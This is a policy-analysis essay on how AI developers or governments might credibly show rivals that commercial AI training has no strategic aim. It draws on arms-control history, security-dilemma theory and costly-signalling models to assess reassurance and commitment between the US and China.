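# Showing without a treaty that commercial AI training has no strategic aim

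## Why a training run does not reveal its purpose

Reassurance, in international politics, is the effort to convince a rival that one does not intend to threaten it. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this hard. A company that trains large AI systems may want only to sell software, while a foreign government suspects a strategic aim, meaning an intention to use AI for military or coercive advantage over other states. Without a treaty that provides for rules and inspections, a government or company that wants to dispel the suspicion has to act alone. It can declare a policy, publish how it uses its computing power, admit foreign observers, give something up or bind its future conduct. The state or developer offering reassurance is called the sender, and the rival government judging it is the receiver. Most writers on the subject treat the United States as the sender and China as the receiver,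 but the problem is much the same if the roles are reversed.

### What an outsider can see

A training run produces an AI model. The developer feeds huge amounts of text, code and images through a program with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. Specialised chips change the weights step by step until the program predicts the data well. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI.

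Outsiders can see much of the infrastructure used for AI training. Satellites photograph the data halls, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Chip purchases leave traces in trade records and company accounts, and a site that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, counts these trackable inputs among the reasons to think developers might one day be able to prove their good intentions. Analysts can use information about a site's buildings, power and chips to estimate how large a model it could train.

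The same figures give almost no indication of what the model is for, because the chips do the same arithmetic for a drug company as for a weapons laboratory. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) traces this ambiguity from a model's inputs to its capabilities, the applications that developers build on it and the settings in which people use it. Compute set aside for climate modelling would serve equally well for simulating a military campaign. Doctors can use a diagnostic model in a hospital or for triage on a battlefield, and an intelligence agency can repurpose a model that a retailer bought for customer support.

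Much of the specialisation also comes late. Developers usually train a general model first and then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller body of data for particular work. During the expensive first stage, the developer may not yet have decided on many of the model's uses, so an analyst watching that stage could not identify them. Hickey thinks that, of the inputs to AI, compute still gives outsiders the best chance of telling civilian from military work. Large models might help analysts sift evidence at scale, but they also make false information easy to produce, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

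### Distinguishability, integration and the dead zone

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so the label "dual-use" does little to tell technologies apart. In a 2023 study of twenty-four technologies that modern states have armed themselves with, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe replaced the label with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

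The history of long-range rockets shows how much it matters whether military and civilian uses can be told apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space missions and its missiles. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Americans wanted inspectors at both space and missile sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. Over the following years, space rockets became larger, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known pads with extensive equipment around them, while the armed forces moved their missiles into hardened underground silos. American intelligence analysts could then tell the two apart, and in the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections.

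Biotechnology has no equivalent of the missile silo. Many biological agents are microscopic, and laboratories handle them for both peaceful and military purposes. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but Vaynman and Volpe treat it as a flawed exception because of its severe verification problems.

The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection reveals. An inspector in a nuclear power programme learns little beyond nuclear work, which helps explain why many states accepted intrusive inspections even though the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. An inspector in a drone factory may learn how a country would equip much of its army, as well as valuable trade secrets. When a technology is highly integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need very close access and the owner has the most to lose by granting it.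 Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They place drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology and satellites from the 1970s onward in it, and they expect AI to belong there too. They repeat that judgement in their chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, where they also propose that leading states and firms agree to make military AI recognisable.

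A commercial training run poses a problem much like one that arose in the late 1970s, when the superpowers tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet side repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans replied that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon in any respect, but they struggled to devise a way for Moscow to check. Even if their assurance about this civilian spacecraft was sincere, the Soviets had no way to test it.

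Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, its path of development, how its owners deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. By nearly all of these criteria, the purpose of a large training run is hard to distinguish. The data centre looks the same from above whatever the model is for, and development follows the same path for commercial and military purposes until fine-tuning or later. Deployment is a little more informative, since a company that sells a model to millions of customers plainly has a commercial use for it, though it may also have another. Conversion can be very fast because a trained model is a file, which a developer can copy to a defence ministry without retooling any machinery. The ministry would still have to test the model and fit it to military equipment, which Hickey rightly includes in the cost of conversion, but little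 of that work need be visible from outside.

The dead zone is uncertain evidence about AI, which was not among the twenty-four cases. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, and their conclusion about AI is a forecast based on a pattern in which only five technologies fell in the dead zone. Their theory also concerns negotiated limits. A sender acting alone needs no one's agreement and can choose what to reveal, so unilateral reassurance might work even where arms control fails. But the receiver still needs enough information to tell commercial from military work, and the sender still has secrets to protect. Brundage describes the same tension and considers the problem hard but "not obviously impossible", pointing to the inspections that rivals have carried out at nuclear weapon sites and chemical plants.

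### Why a rival might act on its suspicion

Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma is the classic account of how such uncertainty affects states. When one state tries to make itself safer, it often makes others less safe. The others arm in response, and both sides can end up worse off even if neither wanted a conflict. Jervis argues that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Commercial AI poses a version of the second difficulty. A firm that doubles its compute to serve more customers also increases the capability its government could draw on, and a rival that cannot tell why the firm expanded has to plan for that added capability.

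The most dangerous plan is preventive attack, the use of force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the fear that would drive such an attack. A government might believe that AI will give its rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rival could impose its will on other states and keep doing so. The government might then risk even nuclear war to prevent that.

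Their formal model contains a simple condition for when the rival holds back. Let *V* be what the rival would lose if the leading state exploited its advantage, and *c* what the rival would lose by fighting now. Let *p* be the probability that a leading state with restrained intentions today turns aggressive before the advantage arrives. Waiting costs the rival *pV* on average, and fighting costs *c*. The rival therefore refrains only if

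*pV* ≤ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

By this reasoning, a government that considers subjugation twenty times worse than a war today would tolerate at most a 5 per cent chance of subjugation, which is a demanding standard for any sender to meet.

The model assumes that the advantage is coming, but Patell and Guest emphasize that real governments cannot be sure of this. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the leading state is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If, for illustration, the rival gives each of these an even chance and treats them as independent, it faces a one in eight chance of such a threat. A leading state that can change only the last estimate may still lower the overall probability enough that an attack no longer looks worthwhile, even without proving that its intentions are harmless.

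There is little direct evidence of how likely such an attack is. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, whose facilitators came away more worried about war. They expected the runner-up to feel justified in attacking because, without a prior agreement on other states' autonomy, the leader's AI could look like a threat to the runner-up's existence. The game is limited as evidence because its players do not suffer the consequences of the wars they start. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites the same exercise when it argues that a race could end in conflict, so the two works should not count as independent evidence.

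In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would allow a first strike effective enough to spare the attacker nuclear retaliation. If he is right, there is much less reason to panic. Karl Mueller answers, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so even a mistaken belief can start a war. Mueller also expects open war between great powers to remain the easiest kind of attack to deter. Sabotage and cyber operations are harder to deter because the attacker may hope to go unidentified. If suspicion about training runs leads to preventive action, these seem more plausible than open war.

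### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A recent case shows that the purpose of a training run may have little bearing on what the resulting model can do. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI, the American developers of Claude and ChatGPT, announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

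Three days earlier, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). SI stands for "Super Intelligence". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the administration were by then coordinating their public statements.

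Nothing in the companies' account suggests that they trained the models to break codes; they were checking what the models could do before release. The result is still something that every signals intelligence service wants. The US government was the first government to hear of it, and its NSA collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. US officials knew of weaknesses that their rivals did not know about for a time, though outsiders cannot establish how long. An intelligence officer in a rival capital could accept that both training runs were wholly commercial and still report that American commercial AI had produced a strategic asset and that the state had received it first.

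The companies made the discovery public and urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Anyone who wanted to exploit the flaws for as long as possible would have kept quiet. That is real evidence, but it concerns what the companies did with the discovery, not why they trained the models. Telling their own government first is not evidence either way, because a firm with purely defensive motives and a firm working closely with the NSA would both have done it. Because so much conduct is ambiguous in this way, scholars of reassurance look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that disadvantage whoever makes them.

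A model intended for broad release can also be both a commercial product and a strategic capability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At first, only trusted testers would have access to its strongest cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

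### Five claims inside "no strategic aim"

A sender who announces that its training has no strategic aim is making several claims at once, and a receiver could believe some of them and reject others. There are at least five:

1. No hidden project exists elsewhere.
2. The owner uses its compute as it has stated.
3. Nobody is building the model for the armed forces or passing it to them.
4. Neither the owner nor its government would use any resulting power to coerce other states.
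5. None of this will change without outsiders noticing.

Good records of what the chips did could, in principle, establish how the owner used them. They would not rule out a second data centre elsewhere, and showing that no such site exists is far harder than showing what happens at a known one.

A military can adopt a model that nobody built for it, which makes the claim about the armed forces less simple than it looks. In dozens of Chinese procurement documents over six months, buyers explicitly requested tools based on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese commercial developer, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. That is few compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement platform carries every day. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and a developer that does so in effect gives its model to every army, including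 its own country's, without signing a defence contract.

Coercion is even harder to rule out, because the claim is about what people would do with power they do not yet have, and inspecting a data centre provides no direct evidence of that. Even if all of a sender's statements are true today, the sender can later make them false by copying a file or signing a contract, and the receiver wants assurance that it would find out in time.

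Brundage's definition of "benignness" addresses some of the same issues. It requires outsiders to have high confidence that (1) the developer will not cause catastrophic harm by accident, enable others to cause it, or let thieves steal the technology and cause it; (2) its statements about risks and how it reduces them are complete and accurate; (3) its statements about how people use the technology and what restrictions apply are also complete and accurate; and (4) it is not planning to harm others intentionally, and there would be visible signs far enough in advance if that changed.

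The five claims leave out accidents and theft, because a developer can be careless without having strategic ambitions. The requirement that statements about use be complete and accurate corresponds to the claims about compute and the armed forces. Brundage's last condition combines present intentions with a warning of future change, which the five claims treat separately. The definition does not mention the hidden project, but Brundage argues elsewhere in the essay that large organisations will always attract suspicion, even if they prove particular projects benign, unless governments can rule out large illicit ones.

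Brundage's definition of benignness deliberately leaves out relative economic harm, where one country's AI allows it to outcompete another. This is reasonable, since otherwise no successful business would qualify as benign, but it limits how much the definition can reassure a rival. Hickey notes that states which widely adopt a general-purpose technology tend to gain power in the international system, because wealth pays for armies and influence. A rival could therefore accept all five claims and still fear the power another country would gain from a decade of purely commercial success.

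### Whose word it is

Whether the sender is a state or a developer matters considerably, because a company and its government know and control different things. The discussion so far has not distinguished between them.

| Claim | What the company can vouch for | What its government would have to vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden project | Its own sites | Every other site in the country, including secret ones |
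| Compute used as stated | Its own records | Any computing the state has reserved for itself |
| No military model | Its own contracts and releases | What the armed forces buy, adapt or requisition |
| No coercion | Very little | National policy |
| No unnoticed change | Its own plans | Future laws, orders and leaders |

Patell and Guest give three reasons why a rival state will not separate a company's aims from its government's. First, the government can buy strategic capabilities from firms that remain independent, and the Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, the government may develop closer ties with the firms later. Third, even if the ties stay weak, a rival may believe they are strong.

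In a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, W. Xiao studied how Chinese military researchers wrote about Google DeepMind after its program AlphaGo had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American power and treated private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". Although AlphaGo played a board game, China's armed forces took its victory over the champion Lee Sedol as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024). Military researchers are not the leadership in Beijing, and they have professional reasons to take foreign technology seriously. But they are among the people who would assess an American company's assurances, and Xiao's finding suggests that many would start by asking what the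 state behind it wants.

American analysts reason in much the same way about China. *Red Lines (2026)*, a study of the security risks of Chinese AI, says that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". A Chinese developer that told Washington its training had no strategic aim would presumably be no more persuasive than an American developer making the same claim in Beijing.

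American firms have not made it easier to believe that commercial training is separate from strategic aims. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* quotes their submissions to the federal government on its AI Action Plan, including one in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and urged a plan to strengthen national security. This may be little more than lobbying worded to appeal to Washington's current mood, but an observer in Beijing can also read it and has no particular reason to discount it.

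A government can also limit what a company may show. In December 2026 the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and restrict commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such rules could have sound defensive reasons. But a developer subject to them would need the US government's permission to keep any promise of full openness to a foreign government about its research.

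## How to test whether a reassuring signal carries information

A government that hears a rival describe its AI training as commercial has to ask how likely the rival would have been to say so if the claim were false. A sender is benign if it has no strategic aim and strategic if it does. If both kinds are equally likely to make the announcement, the receiver has no reason to change its mind after hearing it. The same test applies to every reassuring measure, from a press release to an inspection.

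A sender's bare statement that its data centres are commercial fails the test. A strategic sender has at least as much reason to make it as a benign one. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because making it requires no sacrifice whether or not it is true.

A signal is separating if only benign senders send it, and pooling if strategic senders send it too. Most real measures fall in between, because some strategic senders would copy them and others would not. How much the receiver learns depends on the ratio of a benign sender's probability of taking the measure to a strategic sender's. If the ratio is one, the receiver learns nothing, and it learns more as the ratio rises above one.

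### How strong a signal has to be

The receiver can hold back from fighting without certainty, but only if the total chance of exploitation is at most *c*/*V_B*, where *c* is the cost of fighting now and *V_B* is the loss from exploitation. Patell and Guest derive this limit for the danger that a benign state turns aggressive. The same limit applies to the total, which also includes the chance that the sender was strategic all along.

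Patell and Guest use symbols, so the figures here are only illustrations. If the receiver would lose 10 by fighting now and 100 by being exploited, the limit is 10 per cent. In this example, the receiver initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the sender is strategic, and expects any strategic sender to exploit a decisive lead.

Now imagine a hundred senders that look alike from outside, of which seventy are benign and thirty strategic. If all seventy benign senders make some gesture, no more than about eight of the strategic ones can make it too. Any more, and strategic senders would form over a tenth of the group. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact ratio by dividing the odds the receiver starts with by the odds it can tolerate:

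(0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 3.9

The receiver will refrain from attacking only if a benign sender is at least about 3.9 times as likely as a strategic one to make the gesture. That ratio falls when fewer benign senders are willing to make it. If only thirty-five of the seventy benign senders made the gesture, alongside the same eight strategic ones, nearly a fifth of those making it would be strategic and the receiver would still attack.

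All this assumes that the sender's lead would be decisive. Suppose instead that the receiver gives that only a 40 per cent chance. A sender that is 25 per cent likely to be strategic now poses a 10 per cent danger (0.40 × 0.25), which the receiver can just tolerate. The gesture then only has to lower the receiver's suspicion from 30 per cent to 25, which takes a ratio of about 1.3. It would still reassure the receiver enough if about twenty-three of the thirty strategic senders copied it.

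The difference between 3.9 and 1.3 is large. A measure that seems too weak to reassure a rival convinced that AI will decide everything might be enough to reassure a sceptical one. A sender therefore needs to know what the receiver believes about AI as well as about the sender.

### Four kinds of cost

A sender can try to raise the ratio above one with a signal that would be too costly for a strategic sender. Most of the theory of costly signals comes from the study of threats, where the sender wants to prove that it is willing to fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two types. A leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

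Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these two types differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

| Cost | When the sender pays | How later conduct affects the price | Example in a threat | Example in a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | Not at all | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Building a joint safety laboratory with the rival |
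| Instalment | Later | Not at all | Maintaining the base | Running the laboratory every year |
| Contingent | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat that would humiliate a leader who backed down | A public promise that would ruin the reputation of a sender who broke it |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers the price if it keeps its word | Bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly | A deposit that an outside party returns for good conduct |

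Reducible costs are the least familiar type. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the naval base at Guantanamo. The evacuation did nothing to help the United States win a war, but it reduced the losses Americans would suffer in one, which made the threat of war easier to believe. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek counts this among the key reports that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. To reassure, a signal must instead carry a cost that the sender recovers by staying peaceful.

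A single act often carries several of these costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because the state pays for the troops whatever happens and also becomes likelier to win a war. In his model, states can sometimes bluff successfully with such a mixed signal. The joint laboratory's building is a sunk cost, but a government that opened it with great publicity would also risk embarrassment if it later turned on its partner. An analyst should assess the two parts separately, because only the embarrassment depends on what the government does later.

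### Why an expensive gesture can be worthless

Patell and Guest show that when a decisive advantage is at stake, a sender may spend heavily on reassurance without meaning it. In their game, the sender knows its own type and chooses a signal, and the receiver sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the receiver waits, the sender acquires the advantage and then decides whether to exploit it.

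Ordinary peace has a payoff of zero for everyone, and war lowers each side's payoff by *c*. Exploitation gives a strategic sender *V_D*, the value of dominance, and gives a benign sender nothing. Here *c* stays at 10 and *V_D* is 50.

Suppose that paying a sunk cost would persuade the receiver to wait. A benign sender would pay at most 10, because it would only be avoiding a war that costs it 10. A strategic sender would avoid the same war and also get its chance at a gain of 50, so it would pay up to 60. A price above 60 would deter strategic senders, but any price above 10 would already deter benign ones. At a price of 30, only a strategic sender would pay, and a receiver who understood this would treat the payment as evidence that the sender was strategic.

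Changing the numbers does not help. The strategic sender will pay up to *V_D* + *c* and the benign sender only up to *c*, so the strategic sender is willing to pay more whenever dominance has any value. Spreading the price over many years does not help either, because the sender owes the instalments however it behaves.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that war hurts both kinds of sender equally. A benign sender with extensive foreign trade might have more to lose, and would then give up more to avoid war. But with these numbers, it would have to lose over 60 from a war in which the strategic sender lost only 10 to change the result. A sixfold difference is hard to believe when both kinds of sender would be running much the same economy.

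The other assumption is that the gesture costs both kinds of sender the same, and this one is often false in practice. Quek traces the theory of costly signals to the economist Michael Spence, who defined one kind of signal as an activity whose cost varies with the quality of what the seller offers. In Spence's best-known example, employers can learn something about applicants from their schooling because able people find it easier to complete. A signal works only if its cost differs between the two kinds of sender, so even a ruinously costly one fails if it costs both the same.

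A billion dollars given to charity is poor evidence of benign intentions, since a government bent on coercion could give the same sum. Admitting an inspector to a data centre may cost much less money and be far better evidence, because a government running a military project there would risk exposure, while one with nothing to hide would only be inconvenienced. But if the military project is in another building, both kinds of government could easily allow the inspection, and it would no longer help tell them apart. How much a measure reveals therefore depends on what else the government could be doing.

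### A gesture that costs the strategic sender more

The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. This difference in willingness might explain why a reassuring signal is harder for an untrustworthy state to send. Yoder and Haynes set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). Two states each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile.

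| Outcome | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Cooperation is equally risky for both kinds of state, since each loses 1 if the other side takes advantage. But a hostile state that cooperates with a trusting partner gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have had by defecting, while a benign state gives up no gain by cooperating.

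The states play two rounds, and the first has lower stakes. Suppose that the first round is worth half as much as the second, that each state sees only a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign, and that benign states cooperate in the second round only with a partner that cooperated in the first. Over both rounds, a benign state can then expect 0.2 if it cooperates in the first round and 0.1 if it defects, whereas a hostile state can expect 0.1 if it cooperates and 0.2 if it defects. Benign states therefore cooperate in the first round and hostile states defect, so a state's first move reveals its type.

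With these payoffs and this level of trust, hostile and benign states behave differently only when the first round is worth between 40 and about 67 per cent as much as the second. If it is worth 30 per cent as much, a hostile state does better by pretending to be friendly and betraying its partner in the second round, when there is more to gain. If it is worth 80 per cent as much, a benign state finds it too risky to cooperate.

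Offensive realists, who believe that great powers must always prepare for the worst from one another, deny that this middle range exists in practice. Yoder and Haynes report their objection that a cooperative gesture is too dangerous even for a benign state when states are insecure, and that a hostile state can safely copy it when they are secure. Kydd answers that a suitable range exists however little the states trust each other, because a hostile state always has an extra reason to refuse. The states need only begin with smaller stakes. Kydd's answer follows from the model, but the mechanism worked less well in laboratory experiments than the theory predicts.

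The objection is stronger as a practical warning. Some range of first-round stakes works at every level of trust, but the range is narrow when trust is low. If each state sees only a 5 per cent chance that the other is benign, the first round has to be worth between 10 and about 11 per cent of the second. No government could set the stakes that precisely, since it would have to know how much its rival trusts it. Setting them too low does less harm than setting them too high, because hostile states then cooperate only some of the time and the gesture still carries some information.

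Kydd's model also shows why the sunk-cost game gives such a bleak result. In Kydd's first round, a hostile state that pretends to be friendly gives up a real chance to exploit its partner. In Patell and Guest's game, there is nothing to exploit until the decisive advantage arrives, so a strategic sender that pretends loses only what it spends on the gesture. To use Kydd's mechanism, an AI developer or its government would have to give up something today that a strategic sender badly wants and that is worth a fair share of what such a sender hopes to gain later. If that gain is dominance over other great powers, few things that a sender could give up this year are likely to be valuable enough.

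### When the honest sender also pays

A reassuring signal can fail because strategic senders copy it or because benign senders do not send it. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the second problem makes reassurance systematically harder than threatening. A state that buys weapons to prove its resolve can use them if war comes, which partly offsets their cost, but a state that cuts its forces to prove its good intentions is more exposed to the receiver and to any third country that might attack it.

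The same would be true of AI. An American developer that slowed down to reassure China would also fall behind its other competitors, and a benign developer might well refuse for that reason alone. Each benign refusal lowers the ratio, as in the example where half the benign senders did not send the signal. If many benign developers would refuse, a refusal is also only weak evidence of a strategic aim.

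Yoder adds that the receiver may not know which of the sender's aims a signal concerns. China may be pushing for control of the South China Sea to gain natural resources, regional military power or control over shipping, or for reasons of national identity. The United States would find some of these motives much more alarming than others, and a state with the alarming motives would have every reason to claim the others instead. Similarly, a company's openness about its training may be excellent evidence that the company wants to sell software, but still give a foreign ministry no evidence of what the company's government would do with the model.

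### Penalties that work without revealing anything

A contingent cost can protect the receiver even if it never learns what kind of sender it faces. Suppose that any sender who exploits a decisive advantage incurs a penalty of at least 50. A strategic sender would gain only 50 from dominance, so it has no reason to go ahead. Both kinds of sender promise restraint and keep the promise. The receiver still believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the sender is strategic, but the risk of exploitation in the model has fallen to zero.

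Even if strategic and non-strategic senders would both send the same signal, the receiver can be safe if sending it also binds the sender. It therefore helps to separate signalling from commitment, which Martin (2010) observes in *International Institutions* that scholars often confused before Fearon's work. A signal changes what the receiver believes about the sender, while a commitment changes what the sender will find worth doing. The receiver can test a signal by asking whether a strategic sender would send it too, but for a commitment should ask whether a strategic sender that had made it would still profit from breaking it.

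A penalty of 40 would not deter the strategic sender in this game. It would make the promise, wait for its advantage and still make a net gain of 10, so the receiver would still face a 30 per cent danger. In reality, nobody knows what dominance would be worth to a particular government, and the cut-off would be less sharp. A larger penalty would deter more of the possible strategic senders, but the receiver would want one large enough to deter the greediest government it thought plausible.

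Reducible costs have the same threshold of 50. The sender has already handed over the money or assets, such as computing power held abroad where the host could seize it, so the receiver does not have to rely on voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise years later. But at least as Patell and Guest set up the payoffs, the sender also loses the deposit if the receiver attacks anyway.

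A penalty does reveal the sender's kind in one special case, when a strategic sender fears that leaving a decisive advantage unused could let its rival build powerful AI and erase the lead. Suppose the sender values this danger at a loss of 15, and the penalty for exploitation is 70. Making the promise and breaking it brings a net loss of 20, keeping it brings a loss of 15, and refusing to promise and fighting at once brings a loss of 10. The strategic sender therefore fights, while a benign sender willingly makes a promise it never expects to break. The penalty separates the two kinds in this way only if it is at least *V_D* + *c*, which is 60 here, and the strategic sender's loss from restraint is at least *c*.

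The receiver learns the truth in this case only because a strategic sender would choose war over a promise. Yoder notes that models of reassurance consistently produce a similar result, in which the greediest states do not bother to hide their aims. The senders with good reason to hide their aims are the moderately ambitious ones.

A more drastic alternative is a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the sender's ability to do what the receiver fears. Patell and Guest give the example of AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that would refuse to use them even if their owner ordered it. In the game, the sender no longer has a final choice to make, so neither the value of dominance nor the sender's character matters. But the receiver would have to be sure that the guarantee was real and that no other system existed without it.

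### When power and intentions change

Everything so far assumes that a penalty keeps its value and that the sender's intentions stay the same. Patell and Guest doubt both assumptions.

The power-shift problem is that the sender will be much stronger when it has to keep its promise than when it makes it. A fine that would cripple a country today might be trivial after AI had multiplied its economy. The governments meant to impose the penalty might also be unable to, since a state with a decisive advantage would depend less on trade, allies and goodwill. The penalty works only if the strategic sender in the example expects to lose 50 when it could exploit its lead, however large the penalty looked when it made the promise.

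Past good behaviour is also weak evidence of a state's intentions if a hostile state would have behaved the same way. Yoder gives the example of American attempts to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China mostly cooperated with US-led institutions, but a hostile China would have done the same while it was relatively weak, so Washington could learn little from the cooperation. In AI the roles may be reversed. If the United States is about to become much more powerful, it is the rising state in Yoder's sense, even though it is already the strongest. Its restraint while rivals can still retaliate is weak evidence of what it would do if they could not.

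Formal studies have found that signals often remain partly credible when power is shifting, and Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible in those conditions. The receiver can help keep signals credible by taking some limited precautions whatever the sender does. A strategic sender then gains less by pretending, because good behaviour no longer gives it complete freedom to grow stronger.

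A benign sender may also not stay benign. Elections and promotions replace the people in charge, and those who remain may change their minds once dominance is within reach. In the running example, where the limit is 10 per cent, a receiver who saw a 15 per cent chance of a later change would not be reassured even by proof that the sender was benign today.

Smaller doubts about whether a benign sender will stay benign also raise the standard of evidence. Suppose the receiver expects one benign sender in twenty to turn aggressive. Evidence about the sender's present aims cannot remove that danger, which uses up nearly half of the receiver's 10 per cent limit on total danger. The receiver can then tolerate only about a 5 per cent chance that the sender is strategic today. For the gesture to be reassuring enough, a benign sender must be 7.7 times as likely as a strategic one to make it, roughly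 double the original 3.9.

A large enough penalty would restrain a sender even after its intentions change, which evidence of good character cannot do. Patell and Guest treat every sender that turns aggressive as one that will exploit its advantage, but this follows only if the new leaders stand to gain more than the penalty. If they value dominance at no more than 50, a penalty of 50 that keeps its value would restrain them just as it restrains a sender that was strategic from the start. Changing intentions therefore weaken signals more than commitments, while shifts in power weaken both.

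Instalments also look more useful once intentions can change. Quek points out that a sender can often stop them, which makes them unreliable as proof of resolve. But a missed instalment could serve as a warning to a worried receiver, provided that leaders who had turned aggressive found the instalments harder to keep up than their predecessors did. Such leaders would quietly go on paying if the instalment were merely money, but if it were continued access for inspectors, they might have to choose between ending the visits and risking discovery.

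Patell and Guest note that a rival expecting to catch up within a few years needs protection only until then. A penalty or guarantee that would be too weak as a permanent arrangement might therefore be enough for the sender to reassure that rival.

### How much depends on a decisive lead

The most questionable number in the example is the loss of 100 from exploitation, which represents a near-total loss of the receiver's independence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that no AI lead is likely to inflict such a loss on a nuclear-armed state.

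The argument depends on the fact that a state whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. Before 1945, a state had to defeat the enemy's army first, so a country with a larger economy and more soldiers could usually impose its will. North Korea's economy is minuscule beside those of its main adversaries, but its nuclear forces make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which the bids are risks of nuclear war and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent.

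A state with superior AI could escape this condition only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or building an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full, and the rival could add decoys or choose its movements at random. A state that faced a perfect missile shield could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Better AI would not remove these difficulties, because many of them come from missing information and unreliable equipment.

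Suppose Fearon is right and the worst a nuclear-armed receiver has to fear is losing some disputed territory and influence, which it values at 30 instead of 100. Its limit rises from 10 to 33 per cent, which is above its initial suspicion of 30 per cent, so it would hold back without any signal. The strategic sender's gain would also shrink, say to 15, so a penalty of 15 would be enough to restrain it. Sunk costs would still fail, because the strategic sender would accept a cost of up to 25 for peace and the benign sender only 10.

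The argument has limits, some of which Fearon acknowledges. It applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, and most countries have none. It does not rule out that an AI lead could help a state seize territory that its rival does not consider vital, or that a one-sided advantage in cyber operations could greatly strengthen conventional forces for a time. A receiver that rejects the argument will also go on using the higher figure, even if that figure is wrong. A sender might reassure such a receiver more by spreading a sober view of what AI can do than by any gesture about its own intentions.

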